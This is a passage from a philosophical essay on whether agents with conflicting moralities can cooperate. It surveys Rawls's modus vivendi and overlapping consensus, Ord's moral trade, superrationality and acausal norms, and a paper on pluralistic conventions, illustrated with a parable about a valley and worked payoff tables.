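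Moorhouse was also less pessimistic in the thread than the essay might suggest. He said it was coherent to value whatever is ultimately valuable and to trust that the processes guiding the future will converge on it. He thought the essays had made this position harder to hold but had not refuted it.

Another reader questioned the comparison with an island, since by MacAskill and Moorhouse's own account the ship will probably miss it. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and suggested improving the ship so that it moved reliably towards better ones. The clan, the guild and the bees could make such an improvement by agreeing not to attack one another, without having to agree where the ship should go.

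## Cooperation without a shared morality

The clan, the guild and the bees could agree to leave one another alone while disagreeing about almost everything else. The fifth premise is that agents who recognise the shared structure have reason to act on it. But agents may also have reasons to protect one another that don't depend on a shared structure. If those reasons are strong enough, universal co-protection may be possible without one.

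### Truce and consensus

John Rawls distinguished two kinds of agreement between people whose moral and religious views conflict. A modus vivendi is a truce that each party keeps because it serves its interests, and it lasts as long as the balance of power does. In an overlapping consensus, each party supports the terms for its own moral reasons. For example, monks might keep the peace because they think God forbids killing, and a guild because it thinks honest dealing is a duty.

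Rawls (1987) argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that an agreement based on interests alone can't be stable, because it depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". A clan that keeps the peace out of self-interest might benefit from raiding again if it doubled its number of fighters, while a monk who keeps the peace for religious reasons would still have those reasons.

Rawls contrasted his view with that of Thomas Hobbes, who appealed to people's fear of death and their wish for a comfortable life. In Rawls's reading, Hobbes relied on these motives because he saw no other common ground in a society split between religious sects and between Crown, aristocracy and middle class, not because he thought people were entirely selfish. Rawls thought citizens of modern democracies had more common ground, because three centuries of democratic thought and practice had given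 them some shared political ideas. The valley lacks this common culture, and civilisations that have never met have even less in common. Rawls's consensus is therefore harder to extend to all agents than it may seem.

In *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, the political scientist Jacqueline Basu (2021) argues that an agreement based on self-interest need not be fragile. She draws on formal models of democracies that last because citizens have selfish reasons to uphold them. For example, a party that loses an election may accept the result because it hopes to win the next one and would lose a lot by revolting. Basu argues that such citizens will also compromise and tolerate one another, and that their agreement can survive changes in who holds power. This is a good reply to Rawls where institutions give the losers another chance to win. The clan and the guild have no such institutions,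 and a group that expects to stay in power permanently has nothing to gain from an agreement to take turns.

Universal co-protection could be either kind of agreement, since it is defined by what agents do, not why they do it. In the valley, it would probably be a matter of principle for the monks and a truce for the clan and the guild. But a truce mainly protects those who could hurt the others by breaking it, and the tinker couldn't. Uncertainty about who will be strongest gives the powerful some selfish reason to include him, but a weak one if they are fairly sure of their position. So a pact that reliably covered everyone would have to be an overlapping consensus among at least some powerful members, even if the rest treated it as a modus vivendi.

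### Moral trade

People can also bargain over their moral aims. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

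Trade is possible even when two people want opposite things. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the charities are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out. Both think Oxfam is a good charity, so they agree to give it the money instead.

To add some invented figures, suppose each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does half as much good as a dollar to their own campaign, and a dollar to the other side does as much harm as a dollar to their own side does good. The table shows how much good each thinks the two gifts do together, measured in dollars to their own campaign, with Rebecca's figure first.

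| | Christopher gives to Oxfam | Christopher funds gun control |
|---|---|---|
| **Rebecca gives to Oxfam** | 1,000, 1,000 | −500, 1,500 |
| **Rebecca funds gun rights** | 1,500, −500 | 0, 0 |

Keeping the deal gives each a result worth 1,000 instead of 0 by their own standards, without either changing their mind about guns. The deal can work even if each overrates their own side. Ord supposes that each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each then thinks the two campaign gifts have the same net effect as $500 for their own side, so $2,000 for Oxfam is better if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

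Sometimes no simple deal suits both parties. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more on a Sunday afternoon by working together, but each would rather work alone on their own project than join the other's. If the chance comes up every week, they can take turns. If it comes up only once, they can toss a coin, or one can join the other's project in return for a donation to a charity of their choice. The clan and the guild could decide in the same way whether to repair the clan's bridge or the guild's road.

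Moral trade works because the parties disagree about moral questions, such as guns or meat. If they all cared about the same things to the same degree, they would have much less to trade. Agents can therefore have moral reasons to cooperate without recognising any structure that their moralities share.

### Trust, verification and threats

The table above is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Christopher does, Rebecca gets a better result by her own standards if she secretly funds her campaign, and the same is true of him. Each must therefore be able to trust the other to keep the deal, which Ord calls factual trust. Friends may take each other's word. Others can ask to see receipts every year and end the deal if they find cheating, which turns a single encounter into a repeated one. Each can also leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if they break the agreement.

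Someone who thinks it is always wrong to lie or break a promise makes a reliable partner, even for people who don't share that morality. Ord points out that consequentialists have a particular problem, because most forms of their view would require them to break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer.

Each party also needs to trust that the other wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria gains nothing if Paul was about to give up meat anyway. Receipts can't show whether he was, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done in five years' time. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between friends, or with people of known good character. A civilisation dealing with an alien species would have neither advantage.

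Trade can also encourage people to do harm so that others will pay them to stop. Ord gives the example of someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to give it up. He thinks this would reduce the gains from trade but wouldn't make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse. That seems right about offers, but someone can make a threat without waiting for an offer. If the monks paid ransoms, the raiders' chief would have a reason to kidnap more travellers. A firm policy of never paying would remove that reason, but the next captive might die as a result. MacAskill and Moorhouse had threats like these in mind when they warned that bargaining could destroy much of the future's value.

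Even an honest trade can hurt people who take no part in it. The clan and the guild might agree that neither will interfere when the other robs a nearby village. Ord thinks that if people of all moral views trade, the harm to outsiders is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits, since many trades also help outsiders. This would reassure the villagers only if they could make offers of their own.

### Superrationality

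Checking and deposits require some contact between the parties, but the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a reason to cooperate that requires none. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* simplifies Hofstadter's 1983 thought experiment. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply "C" or "D" without consulting the others. Each "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 people, and each "D" adds $5 to the sender's own payoff. They care only about their own money, and the letter tells them that they all think alike about such puzzles.

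Each person gets $38 if everyone replies "C" and $5 if everyone replies "D". But whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by replying "D", so by the usual analysis everyone should reply "D". Hofstadter answered that people who think alike will probably reach the same conclusion, so each should expect more of the others to reply "C" if they reply "C" themselves. He called this way of cooperating superrationality.

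The valley's raiding game shows how alike two parties have to be. The clan and the guild use the pass once only, with the standard payoffs of 3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both raid, and 5 and 0 if only one raids. Let *p* be the probability that the guild makes the same choice as the clan, whichever choice the clan makes. The clan's expected payoffs are

holding back: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

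raiding: 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

Holding back is better when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, which means 7*p* > 5, or *p* > 5/7. That is about 71 percent.

| Chance of the same choice | Holding back | Raiding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

The argument works only if the clan's choice is evidence of what the guild will choose. A trustworthy guild isn't enough. If the guild holds back 90 percent of the time regardless of how the clan reasons, the clan gets 2.7 on average by holding back and 4.6 by raiding.

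Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because they think an agent should judge an act by what it causes. Let *q* be the probability that the guild holds back. The clan can't change *q*, so *q* should be the same whether the clan holds back or raids. Holding back is then worth 3*q* and raiding is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*, so raiding is always better by 1 + *q*. A causal decision theorist can agree that similar groups tend to choose alike and still say that this gives neither group a reason to hold back, because one group's choice is evidence of the other's but doesn't affect it.

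Defenders of superrationality reply that if the other 19 people were exact copies of you in identical circumstances, it would be strange to choose "D" in the hope that they would all choose "C". Oesterheld finds the argument for "D" much less attractive in that case. But the clan and the guild are far from copies, and they know a lot about each other from past dealings. Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for how agents on Earth should treat one another, since they usually have better evidence about what others will do.

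Superrational cooperation requires a shared way of making decisions. A monk and a raiders' chief could therefore cooperate if they reasoned alike about decisions, even though their moral codes have little in common. Two monks with the same code could still fail to cooperate if one was a causal decision theorist and the code didn't settle whether to cooperate.

### Oesterheld's agents who never meet

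Oesterheld extends the idea to agents too far apart to ever interact. He argues that a large enough universe probably contains many minds that reason about decisions as we do but want different things. Each mind's own choices are evidence about what the others choose, and this evidence matters more because they have little else to go on.

Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. It can either reduce suffering a little more, which is worth 1 by its own standards, or create a happy society with art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value them. One such agent, an art-lover, lives in a fascinating but miserable world and could relieve a great deal of suffering with little loss to her own aims. If the two think alike, the first agent's generosity is evidence that the art-lover will be generous too. If her help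 would be worth 100 to the first agent, generosity is the better choice as long as it raises the probability of her help by more than one percentage point.

Oesterheld thinks an agent should help other superrational agents even if they can't return the favour, because its decision may also be linked to the decisions of agents that can. This would protect some of the weak, whom a truce leaves out. But the argument gives no direct reason to help an ox or an infant, since neither reasons in this way. They would benefit only if enough of the cooperating agents cared about them.

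The argument also assumes that distant agents care what happens in places they will never see and that we can make reasonable guesses about their values. Oesterheld calls his claim extraordinary, but his practical advice is far more conventional and includes promoting cooperation, moral reflection and tolerance of different values.

### "Acausal normalcy"

In "Acausal normalcy", Critch also considers agents that have no causal contact, but he expects them to settle on general norms rather than particular deals. In the usual stories about such agents, two civilisations simulate each other and strike a bargain. For example, one might make paperclips, which the other likes, and the other might give some animals happy lives in return. Critch thinks it is far more efficient to reason about other civilisations than to simulate them, and better to work out what many of them would value than to bargain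 with one at a time.

This can seem circular, because each civilisation's decision to support a norm depends on what the others decide. Critch cites Payor's lemma, a result in logic, to show that such reasoning can reach a conclusion. Let *N* be the statement that all parties keep the norm. If the parties have all resolved to keep the norm if they can prove the sentence "if *N* is provable, then *N* is true", and they can all prove they have done so, then the lemma implies that they can prove *N*.

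1. If *N* is true, then "if *N* is provable, then *N* is true" must be true as well.
2. Since this is a matter of logic, anyone who could prove *N* could also prove that sentence.
3. By their resolution, the parties keep the norm whenever they can prove the sentence. Therefore, if *N* is provable, *N* is true.
4. The parties have now proved the sentence.
5. By their resolution, they keep the norm.

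The lemma doesn't determine which norms agents should choose, and it would apply equally well to a norm of robbing strangers. It also requires the parties to know about one another's resolutions, a condition that is hard to meet for civilisations that have never been in contact.

Critch suggests respect for boundaries as the content of the norms. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Most people think a rule against entering someone's home without permission is more important than a rule about following fashion, and Critch thinks this is because the first rule protects a boundary. Under the same norm, an alien civilisation should somehow get our consent before visiting Earth.

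Critch admits that such norms don't enforce themselves. People treat one another badly in many ways, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey the norms.

One commenter on the essay was inclined to give more weight to the norms of powerful beings, because uncertainty about their rank needn't cancel out their advantage. This is a serious problem for a norm meant to protect the weak, since powerful beings would have the most say in which boundaries it covers.

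Another commenter questioned whether agents can do without simulations. Without them, an agent can cooperate only with those it can prove will cooperate if it does, and there may be few of these. Another question was how to treat norms that others hold for practical reasons. Modern medicine weakens the case for following monogamy on our ancestors' behalf if they valued it because it limited disease, but not if they valued it for its own sake. A distant agent would have to guess both what norms others hold and why.

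### The quilt

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can live together without agreeing on values. The paper is about how AI systems should behave among people who disagree, but its argument applies to societies in general. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large quilt of many colours.

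Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that rational agents would eventually agree if they had enough time and information. They treat it as optional, like geometry's axiom about parallel lines, which holds on a flat surface but not on a sphere. They also point out that people still disagree about fundamental matters even with more education and time to think.

In Leibo and colleagues' account, conventions, norms and institutions hold a society together. Traffic rules let strangers share a road without agreeing about where to go. Members of a legislature can disagree about most issues and still pass laws if they follow its procedures. People may obey a rule they dislike because they accept the authority behind it, because they fear punishment, because it benefits them, or out of habit. Rawls would probably consider much of this a modus vivendi. They think such an arrangement can last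 if power is spread among several centres of authority and no group becomes strong enough to dominate the rest.

They also doubt that people can tell which of their own rules other cultures share. A group may punish violations of a local custom as severely as violations of a rule it couldn't do without, so its members can have trouble telling the two apart. A monk who had never left the monastery might think the ban on meat was as universal as the ban on murder. Comparing societies, as Curry and colleagues did, can correct some of these mistakes.

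A commenter on the paper objected that some practices are moral atrocities, and that people should oppose communities that consider such practices essential rather than compromise with them. The commenter preferred to keep a few guiding principles for moral progress, including concern for all beings that can feel.

Leibo and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They deny that "anything goes", because societies that live with deep disagreement often depend on widely held rules, such as those condemning war crimes and other extreme acts. They defend these rules as practical ways to protect diversity and keep peaceful coexistence from breaking down.

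That covers atrocities that threaten the peace, but some atrocities help to keep it. Suppose the clan and the guild both own slaves and agree to return each other's runaways. The agreement removes a cause of quarrels and may last for generations, since the slaves are too weak to disrupt it. Leibo and colleagues could reply that slaves sometimes revolt, or that they should have a say in the valley's institutions. But the slaves may never revolt, and anyone who demands a say for them already treats them as people whose interests count. The objection therefore succeeds against any view that judges conventions only by whether they prevent conflict.

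Another commenter thought the paper misrepresented its opponents, who can accept that people have different values. Leibo and colleagues disagree with the idea that values are fixed before people interact. In their theory, conventions and institutions shape personal values, much as someone who grows up going to rock concerts with friends may come to see himself as a rock fan. A commenter added that biology matters too.

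### Whether cooperation comes first

In the proposal, a shared moral structure is the basis for cooperation. But if people's dealings with one another shape their values, shared norms may instead result from successful cooperation.

Cooperation that begins as a compromise can later become a matter of conviction. Rawls traces modern democracy partly to the wars of religion that followed the Reformation and to the principle of toleration that developed afterwards. As Basu points out, Rawls's account of how an overlapping consensus develops starts from a modus vivendi. People first keep the peace because they can't win, and later come to believe in it. Ord mentions a similar process in individuals, which Aristotle called habituation. Someone who gives up meat as part of a trade may gradually become more compassionate towards animals.

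There is also evidence that some moral attitudes come before cooperation. Bloom noted that very young babies disapprove of physical attacks, long before they could make an agreement with anyone. Even a truce requires each party to think the other might keep its word. It seems most likely that a few simple attitudes, such as a dislike of unprovoked violence, help people start to cooperate, and that cooperation then produces more elaborate norms, which make further cooperation easier.

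If shared norms come before cooperation, groups whose moral codes were alike before they met should make peace more often than other groups with as much to gain from it. If cooperation comes first, similar codes should make little difference at the start, and the codes of groups that keep the peace should grow more alike afterwards. The broad similarities between societies don't show which account is right, because each society may have developed similar rules by solving the same problems among its own members, without ever making peace with its neighbours.

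If cooperation usually comes before a shared morality, the clan and the guild shouldn't wait to find one. They could start with a small exchange that both can check, such as sharing the repair of a bridge, and extend it if it goes well. Agents of very different origin might also be able to cooperate before they shared any norms. But this approach would leave the tinker unprotected as long as the pact included only those with something to exchange.

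### What a shared structure could still add

Even if agents can cooperate without a shared moral structure, having one could reduce how much they need to negotiate. If a hundred groups each negotiated a separate truce with every other group, they would need 4,950 agreements. If they all recognised a rule against killing and robbing from the start, they could negotiate only the exceptions. Ord describes how custom already reduces the need for negotiation in everyday trade. People buy apples without a contract, and greengrocers usually give the right change, even though a short-changed customer would find it difficult to get help from the police.

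A shared structure could also provide a default for first encounters, when there is no time to negotiate. If two armed parties meet in fog on the mountain pass, each may attack because it fears that the other will. If both know that most groups condemn unprovoked killing, each has some reason to wait, which may give them a chance to talk. They have to be able to recognise the default in advance. One commenter on the quilt paper suggested aiming for outcomes that people would be happy with in hindsight, and a reply on behalf of Leibo and colleagues pointed out that people can't coordinate around something they won't know until afterwards.

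A rule against harm would also help with moral trade, because the parties need to agree on what would happen without a deal. If the raiders' chief takes robbery as the starting point, he can offer to stop robbing the monks if they pay him, and call that a trade. If everyone starts from the rule that nobody may rob anyone, the same offer is a threat, and the monks have grounds to ask their neighbours to help them refuse it.
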